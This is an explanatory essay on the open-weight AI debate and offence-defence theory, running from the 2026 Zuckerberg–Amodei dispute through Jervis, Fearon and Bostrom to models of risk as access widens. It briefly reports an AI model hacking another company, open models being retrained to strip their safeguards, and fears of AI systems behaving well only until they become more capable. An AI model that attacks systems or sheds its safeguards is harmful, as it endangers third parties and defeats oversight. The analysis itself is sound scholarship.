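# Does wide access to powerful technology spread power or concentrate it? The offence-defence argument about weapons and AI

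## What is the argument, and who makes it?

People have long disagreed about whether powerful technologies, such as firearms and nuclear weapons, are safer when many people have them or only a few. Since about 2015 they have had the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Some think wide access protects everyone, because people with equal tools check one another and no company or government gets far ahead of the rest. Others think wide access also arms the few who want to do serious harm, so it is safe only where defence improves faster than attack.

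The argument about AI reached a wide public in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered a response that included sanctions against Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. American officials accused the laboratories of stealing research through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. At first 25 companies backed the letter, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). By 3 August more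 than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stayed out, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in a statement on the company's website on 27 July. On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made the fullest recent case for wide access in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The timing was awkward because one of Meta's own models had hacked another company only days before, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

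### Open weights, access and dual use

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. (Zuckerberg and many others call such models "open source".) The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Closed models were still slightly ahead in October 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, put open models a few months behind, with closed models in all of the top eight places on one widely used ranking.

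Access means being able to use a technology. Most people with access to AI can't change it, build it or run it at scale. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to many others. Publishing weights speeds diffusion, but so does offering a closed model for free, and Zuckerberg promises free versions of Meta's tools for billions of people. Someone can therefore favour wide access and still oppose open weights. The risks also differ, because a developer can't withdraw published weights the way it can withdraw a service.

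The dispute depends on AI being dual-use, meaning it can be used both to protect or benefit people and to harm them. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the maintainer trying to fix them and the thief trying to break in. If developers could release the protective capability without the harmful one, there would be little to argue about.

### The case for distribution

Zuckerberg bases his case on two thought experiments about superintelligence, meaning AI whose abilities exceed those of any human. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects courts would be fairer than they are today, when one litigant can often afford much better counsel than the other. His other example is computer security. Someone who had the only cybersecurity superintelligence could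 break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, every system would be more secure than it is now, because the same AI would be used everywhere to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

The two examples look alike but need different support. In court the two lawyers cancel each other out, and a judge is still there to decide on the merits. No judge presides over a computer network. If better tools helped burglars and maintainers equally, networks would be about as secure as they are today. To conclude that they would become more secure, Zuckerberg needs the further claim that equal tools help the defender more. (A defender here is anyone who works to prevent, detect or repair attacks, from a software maintainer to a health service.)

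Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Power is relative, so a tool that everyone holds gives nobody an edge.
2. Most of the people who would hold the tool are benign.
3. Defenders turn equal tools into protection at least as well as attackers turn them into harm.
4. Restricting the tool requires a centre that decides who may have it, and such a centre is itself dangerous.

From these it follows that giving the technology to everyone is safer than rationing it.

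The claim that power is relative works well for contests such as lawsuits, markets and elections, where one party's gain is another's loss. Zuckerberg's example of a business that alone has superintelligence and outcompetes all the others is one of these contests. The claim works less well for destruction. If two neighbours each own a bomb, neither has an advantage, but either can still kill the other. For such harms, the argument has to rely on what defenders can do.

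The companies behind the July letter wrote that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They added that many teams examining an open model will find more of its weaknesses than one team would. Zuckerberg goes further and expects capable, widely deployed models to make systems more secure over time. He cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that used open models to patch its weaknesses. The lawyer example leaves out his further point that in a free society the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence than the people they guard against. With AI, he says, they will also have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models.

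With that addition, everybody still has the tool, but safety depends on the protectors, who are largely the state, having more of it. Zuckerberg is relying on one strong centre of power to make it safe to do without another. He would probably answer that a democratic government is already subject to checks, and he does write that empowered people also balance the power of governments and businesses. But that answer turns the premise that centres of power are dangerous into a matter of degree, which depends on how well each centre is checked.

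He fears centralisation because people's values conflict. Any single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since nobody else would have a system able to check theirs. The letter's signatories had more practical worries: closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, thieves can steal them, and if society depends on a handful of them, each is a single point of failure.

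### The case against

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. A few malicious users, meaning people or groups who would use a capability to cause serious harm, are enough to cause a disaster.
2. There are attacks that a well-meaning majority cannot stop, even with the same tools.
3. Nobody can recall released weights, so a mistaken release is permanent.

The argument's conclusion is that wide access to a capability is safe if defence against it improves faster than attack, and that somebody should find out whether it does before the capability is released.

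The argument is consistent with most people being benign, but the size of that majority may not matter. A million honest users of a model do not undo what one attacker does with it unless their use also defends against the attack, and for some kinds of attack it may not.

Both sides agree that a release is permanent. The signatories of the July letter acknowledged that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they saw no case for prohibition and pointed out that closed models suffer breaches and misuse too. Still, the two kinds of model differ considerably in practice. *Media Monitor* describes how Anthropic screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down an account. A downloaded model has no such screen, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe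 open model to comply with harmful requests.

Amodei's position is milder than his critics portrayed it. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

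Amodei disagreed with the signatories on two points. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was "at least as likely", and he feared it most in biology. The signatories had not used the word "necessarily", however. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they asked for defenders to have comparable tools without claiming that defenders would come out ahead. Amodei's objection applies more directly to Zuckerberg's essay, which appeared two weeks after it.

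Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that decisions rest on evidence about each model. This is a sensible demand, though tests before release can answer only part of the question. They can show how much a model would help someone plan an attack, but not how quickly hospitals, software firms and governments would respond.

Amodei also fears concentrated power. His first concern, ahead of misuse, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. He proposes denying such states advanced chips and stopping industrial-scale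 distillation. The two men therefore disagree about whose power to fear. Zuckerberg's essay is chiefly about the leading laboratories and governments in general, though he too supports controls on chip exports to foreign rivals.

### Where the argument came from

OpenAI began with the case for distribution. In June 2015, six months before its launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that the project should use general AI for individual empowerment, and described this distributed future as the one that "seems the safest" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In the founding statement (2015) now on its website, OpenAI says it believes AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The phrase originally ended "as is possible safely", as reproduced by Conn (2015) in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch and quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar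 Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that, just as humanity restrains its bad members because most people are good, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He thought this far better than a world with one AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes Musk's summary that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible. These answers already contain all four premises of the argument, and the claim about defenders rests on an analogy with ordinary policing.

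The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined that some people in the 1920s foresaw the atomic bomb and feared that one country would monopolise it. They discovered a bomb that anyone could make from the parts of a Model T car, but a small mistake in assembly would destroy the hemisphere. They posted the instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and everyone was dead within a week.

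Alexander thought the founders were wrong to focus on a malicious Dr. Evil, because openness could be dangerous even if nobody was evil. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes his work along the way, Dr. Amoral downloads it and finishes first, so the least careful developer sets the pace. Alexander did allow that the founders' plan made sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily. In that case, many roughly equal systems will emerge and the main question will be who owns them. If AI improves suddenly, or if nobody knows how to control it, distributing copies will not balance power, because the owners will not really control their systems.

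Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, privately accepted much of this. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Sutskever wrote that open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and didn't think it required OpenAI to share the science.

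Zuckerberg argues, more than a decade after Alexander raised the problem of control, that wide use will solve it. He reasons that people will not trust a personal agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, somebody must have made the agents faithful to their users. This inference seems too quick, because wide adoption would show only that the agents behave well in the situations people have met so far, and Alexander was worried about systems that behave well until they become more capable.

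Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, makes a different argument for distribution in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that called for safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their development. Howard distinguishes between using a model through a restricted service and having its weights, which make up the full model. People with the weights can retrain the model, study its inner workings and use it to build better ones, so they pull steadily further ahead of everyone else. He argues that a general-purpose model is as hard to make harmless as a computer or a pen, so requiring models to be safe would in practice limit the public to the restricted service.

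Howard also doubted that the restriction would hold, because model weights are numbers and easy to copy. Leaks would make it hard for a few companies to keep a monopoly, but he argued that access would still be unequal. Large corporations and governments can pay to train their own models, and criminals can bribe or blackmail their way to a copy, while people who obey the law go without. His answer to malicious use was much the same as Altman's: most people "are not Bad Guys", and society is safest when its experts in computer security and biological weapons can all work with the full power of AI. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses and leave the development of models alone.

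Howard's account of how restriction concentrates power is more detailed than anything in the OpenAI statements. He supported the claim that defenders would win with the record of open-source software and a general confidence in people. The proponents of 2026 have mostly relied on the same two things.

### Who stands to gain

Almost everyone in the 2026 dispute has money at stake. Bernoff argues in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"* that, as a rule of thumb, the leaders in a technology market keep their products proprietary, while the companies trailing them argue for openness because it erodes the lead. Meta fits this pattern, since it had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, so it gains when AI spreads beyond a few large customers. Il Foglio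 reports that Nvidia has also committed $26 billion to open models of its own.

Anthropic has the opposite interest. It sells access to closed models, and free alternatives limit what it can charge. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models limit prices even without winning much of the market. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it filed the papers in late October, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his aim.

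Companies' commercial interests do not fully predict which argument they endorse. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and signed the letter, after first holding back. Meta's conduct has varied more than its rhetoric. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then kept its Muse Spark model closed, citing security. In October 2026 it released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Releasing a weaker model while keeping the strongest one closed does not quite fit the argument for equal tools. This does not make either argument false, but it is a reason to give little weight to who endorses which.

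### Which premises evidence can test

Some of the premises need no further testing. Both sides accept that most users are benign and that nobody can recall published model weights. The premise that power is relative is true almost by definition when people compete for the same prize, but it is irrelevant when the danger is destruction.

The argument depends most on the empirical claim that defenders do at least as well as attackers when both have equal tools. Testing it means comparing the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack, a comparison known as the offence-defence balance, and seeing how the balance changes as both sides' tools improve. The answer may differ from field to field. Whether a few malicious users are enough is also an empirical question. It depends on how many such people there are, how much more harm the tool would let each of them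 do, and how both numbers change as access widens. Researchers can study whether a well-meaning majority can stop an attack by looking at one kind of attack at a time, and computer security has a long enough record to start with.

The danger of central control is harder to test. Historians can study what happened to political power in the many cases where weapons spread widely or stayed with a few, but no two cases differ only in who held the weapons. Even with good answers to all of these questions, people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe, which is a judgement about values.

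## What is the offence-defence balance, and can it be measured?

Scholars of international relations developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to explain why countries go to war. They were thinking of armies fighting over territory. They have argued for decades about how to define and measure the balance, and about how much it explains.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Writers on war had long suspected that weapons suited to attack made war more likely. Robert Jervis (1978) turned this suspicion into a theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He began with the fact that no world government enforces agreements between states. A state that is content with what it has can't be sure that its neighbours are content too, or will stay so under their next leaders, so it arms. But many of the arms that protect one state threaten others. The navy Britain needed to keep its shipping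 lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The neighbours then arm as well, and the result is a security dilemma, in which all of them can end up poorer and less safe although none wanted a war.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He split this into how much a state must spend to offset each extra dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it, and whether, given both sides' existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait.

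The answer to the spending question determines whether an arms race dies out. Suppose 50 cents spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack, and each side treats whatever the other buys as a possible threat. One state adds $100 million of arms. Its rival responds with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race ends after the two have added about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the responses are $150 million, then $225 million, and they keep growing. The timing question matters most in a crisis. If the first strike is likely to settle the war, even a peaceful government may attack because it fears the other side is about to.

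The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A line of forts cannot invade anyone. If peaceful states buy forts and aggressive states buy tanks, the peaceful ones can recognise each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour prepares to attack. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
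|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists, but states can often all be reasonably secure. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states get warning of it. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

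Jervis thought the effect of nuclear weapons was equivalent to an advantage for defence. Nobody can fend off a full nuclear attack, but the victim's surviving missiles would destroy the attacker in return. Both superpowers could have this protection at the same time, and he put the American cost of deterring a direct attack at less than 1% of national product. Deterrence can substitute for defence in this way only if the victim knows who attacked and the attacker has something to lose.

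### A ratio of costs

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a definition of the offence-defence balance that is measurable in principle. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) summarises it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

Suppose a country has spent $100 million defending a border, and an invader would need forces worth $300 million to break through. The ratio is 3. If new bridging equipment lets the invader succeed with $150 million, the ratio falls to 1.5. The balance has moved towards attack, although attacking still costs more than defending. An invader with $400 million to spend could win in either case. The ratio shows how hard attack is relative to defence, but predicting who would win also requires knowing both sides' budgets.

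To isolate the balance, Glaser and Kaufmann assumed that both sides use their forces as well as the available technology allows, so that a general's mistakes do not count as a shift in the balance. They considered one particular pair of states, with the geography between them. They applied the ratio to whole wars, since an army can lose battles and still hold its country.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, an unpublished draft, James Fearon (1997) complained that scholars often confused the offence-defence balance with the balance of power, meaning the relative strength of the two sides. The usual view is that tanks gave attackers the advantage in the 1930s. Yet in the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had built their armies around tanks, analysts thought that defenders had the advantage in Europe, even without counting nuclear weapons. Fearon's explanation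 was that Germany had learned to use tanks before anyone else. This early lead changed the balance of power but may have had little effect on the offence-defence balance.

Zuckerberg's example of a cybersecurity superintelligence conflates the advantage of a lead with the offence-defence balance. A sole owner's break-ins would show how much power a lead confers, but they would not be evidence about whether networks would be safer once everyone had the tool. The opposing side can make the same mistake, because a frightening attack by the first group to get a new tool doesn't show that attackers will keep the advantage once defenders have it too.

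### Why the number is hard to get

Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found that scholars were using one term for several incompatible ideas. Some meant how easy it is to conquer territory, some meant the characteristics of particular weapons, and others meant the relative resources that an attacker needs. These definitions can give opposite answers. A nuclear missile is purely offensive if judged by its characteristics, since it cannot shield anything, but it favours defence if judged by ease of conquest, because hardly anyone would dare to invade a country that has one. People who disagree about whether a technology "favours offence" may therefore only be using different definitions.

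Even with an agreed definition, the offence-defence balance is hard to measure. Fearon pointed out that several innovations usually arrive together. Nineteenth-century armies became far more mobile while breech-loading rifles made them easier to shoot, and nobody has a common measure for comparing the two effects. The same innovation can help the attacker in one pair of states and the defender in another. Whether a weapon favours attack or defence also depends on how armies use it and what they use it with.

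Keir Lieber argued in 2000 that the concept of an offence-defence balance is more useful if it covers only technology, because it can then be tested. Lieber concluded that technology explains less than the theory's supporters supposed. Stephen Biddle argued in 2001 that the way armies fight matters more than what they fight with. For example, German panzer divisions raced ahead of their infantry to encircle the enemy, as Bressler and colleagues note, whereas armies that put their tanks in infantry divisions could advance only as fast as the infantry. In Biddle's account, the best defence usually has depth, which means the defender gives ground and keeps forces in reserve for a counterattack.

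Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by assuming that everyone uses their forces well, but Biddle's work suggests that this assumption leaves out most of what decides wars. Fearon answered that the right assumption depends on the question. Assuming that both sides use a technology well helps show what it makes possible, but predicting what will happen next year requires looking at how the actual parties use it. The argument for giving everyone AI tends to assume that defenders will use it well, but the policy decision depends on how well actual hospitals and software firms would use it.

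### What leaders believed in 1914

The First World War shows that informed people can badly misjudge the balance. Bismarck's wars of the 1860s and 1870s had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and European governments expected the next war to be the same. According to Jervis, they therefore signed up allies in advance, kept military budgets high and reacted sharply to each other's increases. Once war looked likely in 1914, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an advantage the other could not make up, and each knew that the other believed this too.

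The governments were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. If they had known this, Jervis argued, they would have rushed to man their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. He thought that the technology of the time could have supported the doubly stable world in his table, and that mistaken beliefs had put Europe in the doubly dangerous one. The war might still have broken out because of Germany's ambitions, but the fear of moving second would not have contributed.

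Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war as well, and felt safe with a relaxed military posture. Germany, which wanted to overturn the existing order, looked for a way around fixed defences, and in 1940 it overran France in six weeks.

Leaders seem to have overrated attack more often than defence. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions whose planners expected a swift victory and got years of attrition, from Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 to Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. The list cannot show how often leaders overrated defence, because a government that wrongly thinks an attack hopeless doesn't invade. Still, the generals of 1914 misjudged the balance even though they had studied it all their working lives and could inspect the weapons, and people who estimate it for AI have less to go on.

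### Does an advantage for attack cause war?

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera (1998) made the theory's boldest claim, that arms races, secrecy, failed negotiations and several other supposed causes of war all result from conquest being easy or leaders thinking it is. If he is right, war should be more frequent when the balance favours offence.

The tests that Fearon reviewed compare historical periods and rest on few cases. Ted Hopf compared Europe in 1495–1521 with Europe in 1521–59. War was about equally frequent in both periods although the number of leading powers had changed, and Hopf attributed this to an unchanged offence-defence balance. Van Evera, in his earlier dissertation, studied Europe after 1815 and ancient China during the Warring States period, and found that war was clearly more common when attack had the advantage.

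Fearon objected that Van Evera had counted diplomacy as part of the offence-defence balance. If a third power such as Britain was ready to side against an aggressor, Van Evera treated that as an advantage for defence, and his explanation of the European cases depended almost entirely on this diplomatic factor. Fearon argued that saying defensive diplomacy prevents war is close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it.

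His own test left out diplomacy and inferred the balance from the wars themselves. He counted defence as dominant in periods when wars were long contests of attrition that moved borders very little, and attack as dominant when they were short and decisive. On this measure, defence dominated Europe from 1648 to 1789, and attack had more of an advantage between 1815 and 1914. The theory predicts more war in the later period, but the earlier wars were more frequent and on average bloodier, and the nineteenth century was unusually peaceful.

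Fearon suggested that easy conquest can make rulers cautious. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border province with little fear for his throne. After Napoleon, a ruler who went to war more often risked losing everything, so a negotiated settlement looked better. Fearon still found some support for the theory. Distance and nuclear weapons both favour defence, and neighbouring states have fought each other much more than distant ones, while the major powers have avoided war with one another since nuclear weapons appeared.

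The test is suggestive at best, because it covers one continent and compares a handful of long periods that differed in many other ways. Fearon himself suggested that European governments may have cooperated after 1815 because Napoleon had shown them how dangerous attack had become. If so, an advantage for attack would still be dangerous, and the peace would have come from governments reacting to that danger. His method also needs about 50 years of wars to produce a measurement, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to release a technology this year.

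### Why a middling advantage may be worst

Even if an advantage for attackers makes war more likely, it may not make states steadily worse off. Bressler and colleagues built a mathematical model in which two identical states choose whether to attack each other. In its simplest version, each state has one unit of resources and spends *a* of it on arms. At peace, they split a disputed prize worth γ. If they fight, the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner takes the whole prize, gains another μ from ruling the loser's territory, bears war costs of *c* and never has to arm again. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the states value the future.

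From these payoffs it follows that a state does better by attacking a peaceful rival when its chance of victory *p* satisfies

*p* > [δ(1 − *a*) + γ/2] / *w*, where *w* = γ − *c* + δ(1 + μ).

The top of the fraction reflects what the state gives up by ending the peace, and *w* is the value of winning. With the invented values γ = 0.2, *c* = 0.3, μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a state that spends 20% of its resources on arms should attack only if its chance of victory is above about 66%. If it spends half of its resources on arms, the threshold drops to 44%, because it gives up less by ending the peace.

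In the full model, states choose how much to arm, and the offence-defence balance varies. When defence is very strong, a small army deters attack, and the states are best off. As attack gets easier, they have to spend more to deter each other, until peace breaks down. So far this agrees with Jervis. But arms make the most difference when neither attack nor defence has the advantage, because the size of the army then decides the war. When attack is overwhelmingly strong, the outcome depends on who attacks, so states arm less, and their wars are shorter and more decisive. Welfare therefore follows a U shape as the advantage of attack grows, and is lowest in the middle, where states spend heavily on arms and fight long wars.

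The paper's historical examples include Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could hold much territory. Around 1600, new weapons and better organisation made large conquests possible, and unification brought some 250 years of peace. In China, the state of Qin ended the Warring States period in 221 BC with a nine-year campaign that relied on better siege technology.

In these examples, conditions recover when offence has a very large advantage because one party conquers the rest and the contest stops. That is a strange improvement for anyone who worries about concentrated power, and the model cannot show how the conquered fare under their new ruler because it treats each state as a single actor. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) cautions that a strong advantage for defence is still the best case, and that states would do better to unite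 by agreement than by war. The version posted in October 2024 had not been peer reviewed.

### From states to individuals

The recovery at the far end of the U has no obvious counterpart when the attackers are individuals. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers does not absorb the hospital and end the contest, so another criminal can attack it the next day.

Individuals are also more fragile than states, as Jervis observed. People are easy to kill, whereas a state can usually survive a first blow and so can wait to see what a rival intends. His example of the security dilemma between two people is a police officer in a dark alley, facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. The officer may shoot an innocent person out of fear of being shot first. Elsewhere he compared fortifications to the .45-calibre pistol of the American West, since both were "great equalizers". For the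 argument about access, it matters that a fortress does this by making the weak hard to attack, whereas a pistol does it by letting them kill the strong.

Civilians have protections that states lack. They can call the police, and Jervis noted that they can bar their windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without alarming anyone except criminals. Repairing a software flaw is like barring a window. But an outsider who sees someone using an AI model to search for flaws can't tell whether that person means to repair or exploit them. That puts the model in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive arms look alike.

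Deterrence is much weaker among individuals. It works between nuclear states because a missile can be traced to a state that has cities to lose. Someone who attacks through a computer network or releases a pathogen may stay hidden, and without attribution, meaning proof of who carried out an attack, the victim has nobody to retaliate against. Other attackers would not care if they were caught. Against both kinds of attacker, a society has to rely on defence rather than on the threat of retaliation that made nuclear weapons less destabilising than they looked.

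The cost ratio is also harder to apply to individuals. Glaser and Kaufmann had already abandoned a single balance for the whole system of states, and individuals are far more numerous and more unequal than states. The same tool may favour the defender at a bank with a large security team and the attacker at a rural clinic with none. Researchers have still adapted the concept. Rebecca Slayton has estimated the costs of attack and defence in computer operations, and *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models how the balance changes as both sides invest more. But a ratio for one attacker and one defender leaves out how many attackers there are. A cost of attack that deters all but one person in a million would probably deter everyone if a thousand people had the technology, but would leave about a thousand people undeterred if a billion had it.

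## How does the number of people with access change the danger?

Suppose that *N* people hold a technology that could do serious harm. In a given year each of them has a chance *p* of attempting an attack, and each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding. The chance that any one holder carries out a successful attack is then *ps*. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *ps*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one success is

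1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*.

Suppose a million people hold a technology, each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year (*p*), and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding (*s*). On average there is one attempt a year, and the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% in a year and about 63% over ten years. If a hundred million people hold the same technology, about a hundred try each year and about ten succeed, so at least one success is almost certain. To bring the yearly chance back to 9.5%, *s* has to fall a hundredfold, to one in a thousand.

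| Holders | Attempts per year | Chance of a success if *s* = 0.1 | Chance of a success if *s* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

These values are invented, but they show why a benign majority does not by itself make wide access safe. In the third row, 99.9999% of holders do nothing wrong in a given year, and there are still a hundred attempts. Honest holders reduce the danger only if they lower *s* or deter attackers.

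### How bad is the worst single attack?

Society can tolerate some harms even when at least one attempt is very likely to succeed. Suppose criminals commit ten million frauds a year and the average victim loses $500. The total loss is $5 billion, but it hardly varies from year to year, so banks can cover it with fees. They can also study the frauds and block the most common kinds.

An attack that costs $5 trillion and happens once in a thousand years has the same average cost, but nobody can manage it the same way. No insurer could pay, and a society can't improve its defences by trial and error if the first error ruins it. The average loss is the right measure for fraud, but for an attack with no upper limit on the damage, the right measure is the chance of even one success. Whether a technology is safe to give to a hundred million people therefore depends heavily on the most harm that one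 of them could do with it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a general hypothesis on this problem. He begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

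In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and the explanation would spread the secret. Sooner or later, any inventive science student could work it out. Governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but only after several cities had been destroyed. Somebody sets off the bomb on purpose in this scenario, whereas Scott Alexander's bomb made from car parts went off by accident.

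Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
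- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He calls the few people willing to cause it the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no survey or crime statistics for this figure. He compares the group with malicious hackers, who have many of the same motives, but he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack maliciously.

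The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still leave the world vulnerable. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working together for a year. If they produce one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

In the formula, halving the number of would-be destroyers nearly halves the risk when the risk is small, but barely changes it at ten expected successes a year. For an unknown future technology, Bostrom estimates that halving the number would reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any of five successive powers of ten, halving the number of attackers covers only about 6% of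 that range. A hundredfold increase in access covers 40% of it, so changes in access matter most when they are very large.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, and the thought experiment can't show that some other technology will be both easy to make and as destructive. It does refute the idea that equal access is safe whatever the technology. Bostrom's remedies, intensive surveillance and stronger global governance, would concentrate power to a degree that alarms those who want it distributed.

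### How long would a civilisation last?

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended the calculation over many years. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In his model, *E* is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving *y* years is

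*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

Sotos estimated how large *E* might become by counting people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more. He acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering organisms, but thought a few innovations could raise *E* to 10,000. If each of those people had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be about 700 years, and the risk of its ending would reach 1% after ten years. If all 180,000 had the means, the median would fall to about 39 years.

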